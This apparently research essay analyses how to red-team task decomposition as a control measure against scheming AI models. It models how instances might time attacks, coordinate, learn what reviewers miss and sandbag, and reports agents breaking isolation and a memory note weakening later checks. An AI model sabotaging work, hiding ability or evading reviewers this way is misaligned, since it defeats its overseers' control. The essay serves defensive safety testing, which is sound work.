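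A scheming model whose strategy is to behave well until its developers trust it, and only then attack, has much the same problem. If its instances can't tell early jobs from later ones, some will attack too soon. Piccione and Rubinstein mention the mathematician John Isbell's interpretation of the driver as an organisation whose agents share the same interests, act at different times and follow common instructions. This closely fits the scheming model, with its instances as the agents and its weights as the instructions.

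The example is famous for a puzzle about how the driver should reason on the road. Suppose he has decided always to continue. When he reaches an exit, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off seems to be worth 2 on average, more than the motel. He now wants to abandon his plan although he has learned nothing new. Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Under the best random plan, he should think he is at the first exit with probability 60%, and by Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation he should then continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. If he did that at both exits, he would average only 1. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that his considerations at the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. Testers don't need to settle this, because a forgetful driver can't average more than 4/3, however he reasons at the exits.

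### What recall can be worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. For the driver, this is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. Perfect recall means remembering everything the player once knew, which is less than knowing everything. In one of their games, a forgetful player earns 2/3, a player who remembers earns 3/2, and a player who also sees a chance event hidden from the other two earns 2.

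They prove that when a single player plays as well as possible, recall can add value for only two reasons, and they give an upper limit on how much each can add.

- **Absent-mindedness.** The player faces the same situation more than once and can't tell the occasions apart. The limit is 1/α, where α is the best chance a forgetful player has of making the exact moves that lead to the best outcome. The driver has to continue once and exit once, so α is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the limit is 4. The true value is 3 because he has the motel to fall back on.
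- **Chance events.** The player may see a random event and then forget it. For a single event, the limit is the number of ways it can turn out. If a player has to name a randomly drawn letter twice, and forgets which of four letters it was after the first time, success falls from 100% to 25%.

If a game has neither feature, recall is worth nothing. If it has both, the limit is the product of the two.

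No single limit covers every game. Berker and colleagues describe a player whose memory is reset after each round and who must choose left in the first half of the rounds and right in the second half. The player would always succeed with memory, but without it can do no better than toss a coin each round, which gives a 1 in 1,024 chance of success over ten rounds.

The first feature also separates coordination within a round from learning across rounds. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a team game can be treated as the problem of a single player who forgets things but isn't absent-minded, and that such a player always has a fixed plan as good as any random one. Executors who can tell their pieces apart fit this description, as long as the reviewers don't adapt to them. Instances that see the same input round after round are absent-minded, so they may have to randomise,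 as the driver does.

Memory can also leave every player worse off. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, Alice gives an investment bot called Bobble a free trial before trusting it with her money. If Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over, stealing would probably expose it during the trial, so it behaves well throughout and Alice invests. If it remembers the trial, it will behave well until the trial ends and then steal. Alice expects this and doesn't invest, so both lose. Developers who give a model trial jobs before real ones are in Alice's position. A red team that knows it is in round 15 of 20 has an advantage over a stateless model, even if nobody tells the team how the first 14 rounds went.

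### Four forms of attack

Suppose an attack can take one of four forms, and the reviewers always miss the same one and catch the other three. A red team that never repeats a failed form has a 75% chance of succeeding within three rounds. A team that chooses at random each time has a 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, chance.

The comparison changes if the testers count every success instead of only the first. A team that learns the outcome of each round fails 1.5 times on average before it finds the form that works, and then uses it in every remaining round.

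| What the red team remembers | At least one success by round 3 | Average successes in 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and outcomes | 75% | 18.5 |
| Attempts only | 75% | 5 |
| Nothing, and chooses evenly | 58% | 5 |
| Nothing, and picks one favourite 70% of the time | 45% | 5 |
| Nothing, and always picks the same form | 25% | 5 |

The last two rows assume that the one form the reviewers miss is no more likely to be the favourite than any other. A shared favourite helps instances match one another within a round, but here it makes them slower to find a weakness.

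If a single success would be a catastrophe, the first column of results matters, and a team can reach 75% by remembering what it has tried and working through the list. If harm builds up over many jobs, nearly all the advantage comes from learning the outcome of each attempt.

The 58% may be too high for a real model. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) reports that a model choosing where to fire repeated earlier shots 77% to 91% of the time when it had no record of them. If a stateless model repeated an earlier form of attack in 80% of later rounds, and otherwise picked a new one at random, it would succeed by round three only 35% of the time. The 35% is only an illustration, because the paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and the shooting task has little in common with sabotage.

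Kwon's main experiments concern memories that keep a wrong conclusion and drop the evidence for it. Four of eight models confidently gave a wrong answer when they had such a memory, but declined to answer when the memory was empty. The rule "never repeat a failure" has a similar weakness when the reviewers are inconsistent. Suppose they miss the fourth form only 81% of the time. The team that follows the rule succeeds by round three in 61% of cases, against 49% for the team that chooses at random. But in 19% of cases, the team that follows the rule eventually crosses off the only form that can work and never succeeds. Experienced red teamers would presumably try a promising attack again.

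In the original example, recall is worth 75/58, or about 1.3, for the first three rounds. Berker and colleagues' combined limit for this sequence of moves is 108. The limit is so high because it covers any payoffs attached to the same moves. Testers therefore can't use the theorem to work out how much memory matters in a particular job and have to measure it.

The top row of the table is also hard for a stateless instance to reach. The instance ends when it returns its piece, and any harm may appear weeks later. Unless someone puts the result into a later input, no instance has information about whether an earlier attempt worked. A red team that learns its score after each round therefore overestimates the risk, in this example by a factor of nearly four over 20 rounds.

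Using new people in every round would solve the problem but be expensive. Testers can get most of the benefit by letting the same people return but not telling them their results. These people will still remember their attempts, but without the results their average number of successes is the same as for a team that remembers nothing. Testers should also check whether the inputs show a date or a job number. If they do, a stateless instance could work through the forms in order without remembering anything, and it would belong in the second row of the table instead of the third.

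### Training as memory

Training can partly substitute for memory, even though no instance recalls any episode. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to choose each of the four forms, and each rewarded success during training multiplies the odds of the successful form by 1.1. After 35 successes with one form, the model chooses it 90% of the time. Every later instance has this preference from its first round.

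What the model learns this way depends on what the developers reward. They would not knowingly reward sabotage, but if they reward pieces that pass review, and some contain changes the reviewers should have caught, training can still teach the model what the reviewers overlook.

Some evidence suggests that training can reinforce unwanted behaviour across runs. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke their isolation, and OpenAI then reviewed the training of the models involved. It found that training had reinforced unsanctioned communication between agents in rare cases, and that during one training run the more serious cases became much more common while the overall rate stayed roughly level. The review was retrospective and had no control, so it can't show how the model would have behaved without that training.

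Testers can imitate this kind of learning by separating practice from scoring. The red team would first play practice rounds against the same reviewers and learn the result of each. It would then write its sheet of general rules, and in the scored rounds the executors would follow the sheet without learning their results. The test could underestimate the risk on this point, because people can play perhaps a few dozen practice rounds, while a model may go through many thousands of training episodes. If the model has never trained on the decomposition system or anything like it, practice with results gives the red team an advantage the model lacks.

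The model also learns in steps, because its weights stay fixed until the developers release a new version. If one version finds a weakness during deployment, only later versions can benefit, and only if the developers train them on the records. What they learn may be out of date if the developers have since changed how they review pieces.

### Records outside the model

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver can't use an external device to keep track of where he is. With a notepad, he would earn 4. Many deployed agents have something like a notepad, although their instances are stateless.

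Memory that lasts between sessions has quickly become more common. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) described the lack of human-like memory as one of the most significant differences between AI models and people. It defined episodic memory as a model's ability to recall particular events it took part in after deployment, warned that this ability would make agents harder to understand and control, and proposed that agents not be able to edit their memories. By June 2026, Kwon was describing assistants and long-running agents that carry summaries, notes or retrieved extracts from one session to the next.

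Such notes can change later behaviour without any scheming. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent with a memory tool carried out 20 minor coding operations, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When it asked the user to confirm, the user told it in one of six ways to stop asking, and the agent then wrote itself a note. The researchers later gave agents 300 simulated tasks that called for a check before acting. A model rated the stakes of the first operations at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at a median of 9. The paper concludes that agents overgeneralise from harmless interactions. A note that allows a shortcut in one job can therefore weaken a check in another.

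Shared storage and code repositories keep information too. If this month's job extends last month's software, an executor may have to read code that an earlier instance wrote. It may then see whether an unusual change got past the reviewers, which a stateless instance was not supposed to learn.

The red team should therefore have the same records an instance would have. If the deployed agents keep a one-page notes file, the people should get one page and no private notebook. If an executor sees part of a repository, the person playing it should see the same part, including whatever earlier players left there. If the developers start each instance with no records, the people should start with only what they can't help remembering.

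### Testing the isolation separately

All of this assumes that the developers know which records pass between instances. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR notes that resetting an agent's own memory would have left the agent's messages in place. Restarting every instance therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system is stateless.

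METR describes several limits of its investigation. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the two organizations agreed to limit it to seven questions. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and their data lacked a small part of the agents' activity. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while.

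The incident is even weaker evidence about decomposition. The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, not sabotage a divided job. They had tools and worked for a long time, while an executor that only returns a piece of text has far fewer ways to reach anyone. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack that followed were instances of one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the tens of thousands of agents that started the test took no part. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 22% that no model had ever solved, which suggests that contact would be rarer in ordinary work. The incident shows that isolation can fail on a large scale, but it doesn't give developers a failure rate they could use for a decomposition system.

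They need that rate as well as the red team's result. If isolation fails in a fraction *f* of rounds, and executors succeed at rate *r*₁ when it holds and *r*₂ when it fails, the overall success rate is

(1 − *f*)*r*₁ + *f* *r*₂.

As the decomposition improves, more of the remaining risk comes from isolation failures. Suppose that isolation fails in 5% of rounds, and that executors who can talk to one another succeed 81% of the time. If isolated executors succeed in 35% of rounds (*r*₁), the overall rate is about 37%, and isolation failures hardly matter. If a better decomposition cuts *r*₁ to 1%, the overall rate is 5%, and four fifths of it comes from rounds in which isolation failed.

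A test with human executors can measure *r*₁. The testers put the people in separate rooms, make sure nothing passes between them, and count how often harm results. Security specialists, with help from models, should test the isolation between instances and count any information that gets from one to another as a failure, whether or not it leads to harm. OpenAI says it is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly.

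A simple check is to give one instance a harmless marker and look for it in the others. If it never appears in 300 independent runs, the upper bound on the rate of accidental leaks is 1% by the rule of three. That bound doesn't cover a model that tries to find a channel between instances, so the specialists also have to search for one deliberately.

Letting the red team talk during the scored rounds, in order to cover both risks at once, would measure *r*₂, but the testers wouldn't learn how well the splitting scheme works or how often isolation fails. Developers who got 81% from such a test wouldn't know whether to split the job differently or repair the isolation.

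## How well do people stand in for the model?

Even if the testers match the red team's knowledge, planning and memory to the model's and keep the executors isolated, the executors are still people, who work more slowly than a model, know fewer subjects, get bored and differ from one another. Designers of speech systems had a milder version of this problem decades ago, when they asked people to play machines that did not yet exist.

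### The Wizard of Oz method

In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a hidden person called the wizard does the work of a computer system while the user believes that the system is automatic. The name comes from the children's novel in which a man behind a screen operates the great wizard. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2014), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, describe the method as particularly useful when building the real system would take a lot of engineering. Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Simulating speech systems*, reviewed it for speech systems and suggested a general way to run such experiments. *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook that cites their work, gives three conditions for a useful simulation:

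- A person can imitate the system realistically.
- The designers can specify in detail beforehand how the system will behave.
- The wizard can keep up the illusion that a computer is answering.

A system that searches large databases fails the imitation condition, because no person could do that work in a realistic time. A piece that calls for 2,000 lines of code would fail it too. Testers may therefore have to choose jobs with small pieces, and their results may not apply to jobs with large ones.

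The condition on specification is the hardest to meet. A wizard who plays a speech recogniser should make the same errors as the machine at the same rate, but designers often know only the rate. Testers of decomposition would need to know how often the model recognises a critical piece, falls back on a favourite change or passes up a chance to attack. The handbook recommends repeating the experiment. The wizard starts with full human abilities, the designers write a rough specification from the results, and the wizard follows it in the next phase. This works for designers because they can then build the system to fit the specification, but testers can't make a scheming model fit theirs. Repetition alone could therefore give them consistent results about an adversary that doesn't behave like the model.

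In a test of decomposition, the reviewers should believe that the model wrote every piece, because they might look harder at one if they could tell that a person wrote it. Testers can disguise the human work by putting every piece through the same formatting and mixing in ordinary work by the model. The handbook also requires the wizard to use only knowledge the computer would have, which is much harder to achieve.

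### Playing someone who knows less

Testers who are short of volunteers might show someone the whole job and then ask them to play an executor who has seen only one piece. Experiments on hindsight suggest that this person would play the part badly without noticing. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. Some students estimated the probability of each outcome without being told what had happened. Others first read that a particular outcome had occurred, which was usually false. On average, they rated that outcome 10.8 percentage points more likely than the uninformed students did. In one group told that the British had won, the estimate for that outcome was 57%, compared with 34% among uninformed students.

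The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution. An executor who knows that a function checks passwords may likewise see a giveaway in a variable name that would otherwise have meant nothing to them.

Fischhoff then asked informed students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the gap was still 9.2 points. When other informed students guessed what uninformed students would answer, the gap was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8.

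FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment closest to playing an uninformed executor, in which people try to ignore what they know. But the failures, from 2024 and 2025, leave the size of the effect in doubt.

In their work on the "curse of knowledge", Camerer and colleagues found a similar bias in a different task. They had 51 students read reports on eight companies and predict each company's earnings. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in and tried to guess the first group's average prediction. Their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings. If *u* is the answer of someone uninformed and *i* the answer of someone informed, the guess is

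*g* = *wi* + (1 − *w*)*u*,

where *w* is 0 for a person who ignores the extra knowledge completely and 1 for a person who assumes that everyone has it.

The bias could matter a lot in the ten-piece job. With the strong clue described earlier, a real executor should be 69% sure that its piece is critical when it sees the clue and 3% sure when it doesn't. Suppose executors attack whenever they are more than 50% sure, and an informed player has a *w* of 0.5 (an invented figure). If the piece is critical but shows no clue, the player acts as if 51% sure and attacks, although a real executor would not. If the piece is harmless but shows the clue, the player acts as if 35% sure and doesn't attack, although a real executor would. The player therefore attacks the same pieces as someone who openly uses the cut, and the red team succeeds in 81% of rounds instead of 61%.

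Camerer and colleagues also found that paying students for accurate guesses and telling them the right answer after each one did not reduce the bias. But students who had never seen the actual earnings showed no bias when they guessed the first group's average.

### New people, drawn by lot

Each piece should therefore go to a person who has never seen the rest of the job. Testers can use fewer volunteers by giving each person a single piece from each of several unrelated jobs. But these volunteers may learn how the trusted process works as they go, so the testers have to treat them as having memory across rounds.

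The testers should assign the pieces at random. If they chose a security specialist for the password check, they would be using their knowledge of how the task was divided to help the red team. But random assignment may give a specialist the wrong piece, whereas every instance of the model has the same abilities. The testers should therefore recruit people who could each do any of the pieces.

Each level of affordance also needs its own group of people, because someone who has seen the cut can't go back to knowing only the scheme.

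Testers have the same bias as their players. They know which pieces of the task are critical, so they will probably overestimate what a single piece reveals and let the red team know too much. Someone who has not seen how the task was divided should therefore write the executors' instructions.

### Choosing at random

Executors sometimes need to act unpredictably, for example when reviewers adapt to past attacks. People are poor at this. In *Not That Bad After All*, 398 people tried to imitate coin tosses. They switched between heads and tails too often and kept the number of heads too close to half, perhaps because they wanted every short stretch they could remember to look typical. Suppose an executor chooses between two forms of attack and switches in 60% of rounds instead of 50%. A reviewer who always guesses that the executor has switched will be right 60% of the time.

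Models have a different weakness. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one in four, each time in a fresh conversation. Without a random-number tool, none reliably followed the probabilities, even with a record of their own past choices. With the tool, they followed the probabilities closely. *Failure to Mix* (2025) similarly reports that models could work out the right mixture of choices but failed to carry it out.

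Foster's other experiment was a game in which the models had to work out the mixture themselves. Row chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match Column, who chooses Left or Right and wants to avoid a match. Row's prize for matching on Top is *k* times the basic prize. If Row chooses Top with probability *p*, Column can expect

*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from Left, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from Right.

These are equal only when *p* is one half. Row should therefore choose Top half the time, however large its own prize for Top, because Column could exploit any other mixture. When the prize was eight times the basic amount, the models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In an earlier experiment with people, 96% chose it.

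People would be a good substitute for the models in that case, since both are easy to exploit. But when Row had no reason to prefer either option, the models mostly took the one listed first, and Google's Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies. The models' average was close to one half only because Foster varied the order. The three commercial models in the study were not their makers' flagships, and the flagships may do better.

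If reviewers adapt and instances have no random source, people who vary their attacks even imperfectly will do better than the model, and the test will overestimate the risk. If instances have a random-number tool and the people have no random source, the test may underestimate it. The people should have dice only if the instances have the tool. Otherwise, the testers can measure how often the model makes each choice and have a computer draw the executor's choices at those rates. The Wizard of Oz handbook similarly suggests letting software add speech errors, because it is "almost impossible" for a wizard to fail at random 5% of the time.

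### Eight differences and their direction

The table gives the likely error from each difference if the testers do nothing about it.

| Difference | People compared with instances | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Know fewer fields | Underestimate |
| Speed | Read and write more slowly | Underestimate if the deadline is tight |
| Working time | Can think about one piece for days | Overestimate if the deadline is generous |
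| Parallel copies | Play hundreds of rounds, not thousands | Underestimate of total harm, but not of the rate per job |
| Similarity | Have more varied habits and ideas | Underestimate if choices must match, overestimate if variety helps |
| Randomising | Switch too often, while instances without a tool may hardly vary | Overestimate without a tool, underestimate with one |
| Patience | Want to attack during the session | Overestimate of how often attacks happen, underestimate of how well each works |
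| Motive | Lose little if caught | Overestimate |

A gap in knowledge between people and the model matters more when an attack needs several executors. Suppose a person knows enough to hide a flaw in 60% of pieces, and an instance of the model knows enough to do so in 90%. If an attack has two critical executors, both can hide a flaw in 36% of rounds when they are people and in 81% when they are instances. Testers can narrow the gap by giving people reference works or an AI assistant, as the 2025 safety case did for its red team. The assistant must start afresh for each piece, or it will carry information between them.

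Testers can correct for differences in speed and working time by setting the people's deadline by experiment. They would give people and model instances the same pieces of work, with no sabotage, and adjust the people's deadline until both groups did equally well. This also corrects for average skill. It can't guarantee that the two groups are equally good at sabotage, because someone who writes functions as well as the model may be better or worse at hiding a flaw in one.

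Running more copies doesn't change the success rate per job, but it raises the expected number of successes. If an attack succeeds in one job out of 1,000, a red team that plays 240 rounds has a 79% chance of never succeeding. Developers who ran 10,000 jobs should expect about ten successes.

Thinking alike helps instances of a model make matching choices, but people's variety gives them an advantage when only one of them needs a good idea. Suppose an opening is visible to every executor, and each has a 10% chance of noticing it. If ten people think independently, at least one will notice it 65% of the time. For ten copies of a model, the figure might be little more than 10%, because they tend to notice or miss the same things. Different pieces of the task may lead the copies to different ideas, so their true figure would be somewhere between 10% and 65%.

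### Patience and motive

Impatient people can make attacks look more common and less effective than the model's would be. Suppose one job in 100 offers an attack that works 90% of the time, and the others offer attacks that work 30% of the time. A patient model that recognises the rare job attacks only on that job. A person who plays ten rounds has a 90% chance of never seeing such a job, and will probably attack on every job. On average, people who do so succeed about 31 times per 100 jobs, and the model succeeds 0.9 times. More than two thirds of the people's attacks fail, compared with one in ten of the model's.

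Testers should report success per job and success per attack separately. They can also make patience worthwhile by showing each executor pieces from 20 unrelated jobs and allowing an attack on only one of them.

Motive affects whether an attack happens at all. A red teamer who earns a bonus for success and pays nothing for getting caught should attack at any odds. A scheming model might lose a great deal, since the developers could retrain it. If getting caught costs *c* times as much as success is worth, an attack with success probability *p* is worthwhile only if *p* > *c*(1 − *p*), which means

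*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If *c* is 5, a model would attack only if its chance of success were above 83%. Executors who know the cut and have agreed on change A succeed 81% of the time, so the model would never attack, while a paid team would attack in every round. Testers could fine people who get caught, but they don't know how strongly getting caught would deter a model. It is more honest to report 81% as the success rate if the model attacks, and to estimate separately how often it would attack.

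### Neither a ceiling nor a floor

In 2026, people and models each have advantages. Instances of related models agree by default more often than people do, and models with a random-number tool follow set probabilities closely, while people struggle even to imitate coin flips. People have been better at devising attacks. METR, one of whose researchers spent three weeks red-teaming at Anthropic in early 2026, reported that the company's agents were much worse at this than people. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, people also use judgement to move between attacking and evaluating the result, while automated systems largely give these roles to different agents. A person can therefore notice halfway through that a change looks suspicious and revise it, even if nobody planned for this.

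These comparisons can go out of date within months, and a modest improvement in the model can reverse the overall result. Suppose two critical executors must each devise a workable attack, and their attacks must then match. People devise one 80% of the time, and their attacks match in 25% of the rounds where both do, so they succeed in 0.8² × 25% = 16% of rounds. Instances of the model devise one only 30% of the time but match 60% of the time, so they succeed in about 5%. If a new version devises one 60% of the time, its success rate rises to about 22%, which is higher than the people's even though it is still worse at devising attacks. A human team's success rate therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the model's.

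### Instructing a model to play the adversary

Testers could avoid many of these differences by instructing the model itself to attack. Its instances would have the right knowledge, speed, habits and memory, and they could play thousands of rounds without volunteers. The model may refuse, but the testers would see the refusal. Covert underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, it has to be judged against an ability that the testers may not know.

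A scheming model would have a reason to hold back, since developers who saw it succeed would probably improve the safeguard. *Propensities Please* gives a model a similar incentive. The researchers give it the goal of helping as many users as possible, and warn it that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities will lead to further training that stops it from doing so. In the scenario, the model has answered ten questions correctly and will lose its ability to sabotage if it answers one more correctly. The researchers also tell the model to underperform covertly, so a low score in this set-up would not show that a model would hold back without being told to.

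In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team built some models that deliberately underperform unless given a password, and others that perform normally. Each underperforming model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which proved that it was capable of the higher score. Testers of decomposition could use a similar model to check whether they would notice an executor holding back. A real scheming model comes without a password, so passing this check would not prove that the testers could catch one.

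The researchers let the red team train models directly to underperform because future models may not need to reason in writing before they sandbag. They call this assumption "likely over-conservative for today's systems". If they are right, a current model may still reveal in its written reasoning that it is holding back, although the newer of the two Claude models that UK AISI compared mentioned less of what it noticed.

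Holding back can only lower a model's score. If instructed instances succeed in 40% of rounds, they can do the task with that instruction, but a 2% success rate could reflect either inability or reluctance. The instruction also helps the instances, because it gives them all the same goal and may suggest where to look. A scheming model would need to have that goal in its weights, so the 40% may still overestimate how often it would succeed without the instruction.

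People and instances can also divide the work, with a few skilled people writing the sheet of general rules and instances of the model following it. The people would supply the strategy, which automated red teams usually need someone to specify, and the instances would work with the model's own habits, speed and blind spots. As a check, a separate group of people should do the same jobs with the same sheet.

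Suppose the people succeed in 60% of rounds and the model's instances in 10%. The testers can give the instances honest versions of the pieces and measure how often they recognise the critical pieces and make the same choices as one another. If the instances do well on these measures and fail only when asked to attack, they may be holding back. Until the testers can explain the gap, they should plan for a model that can succeed in 60% of rounds.
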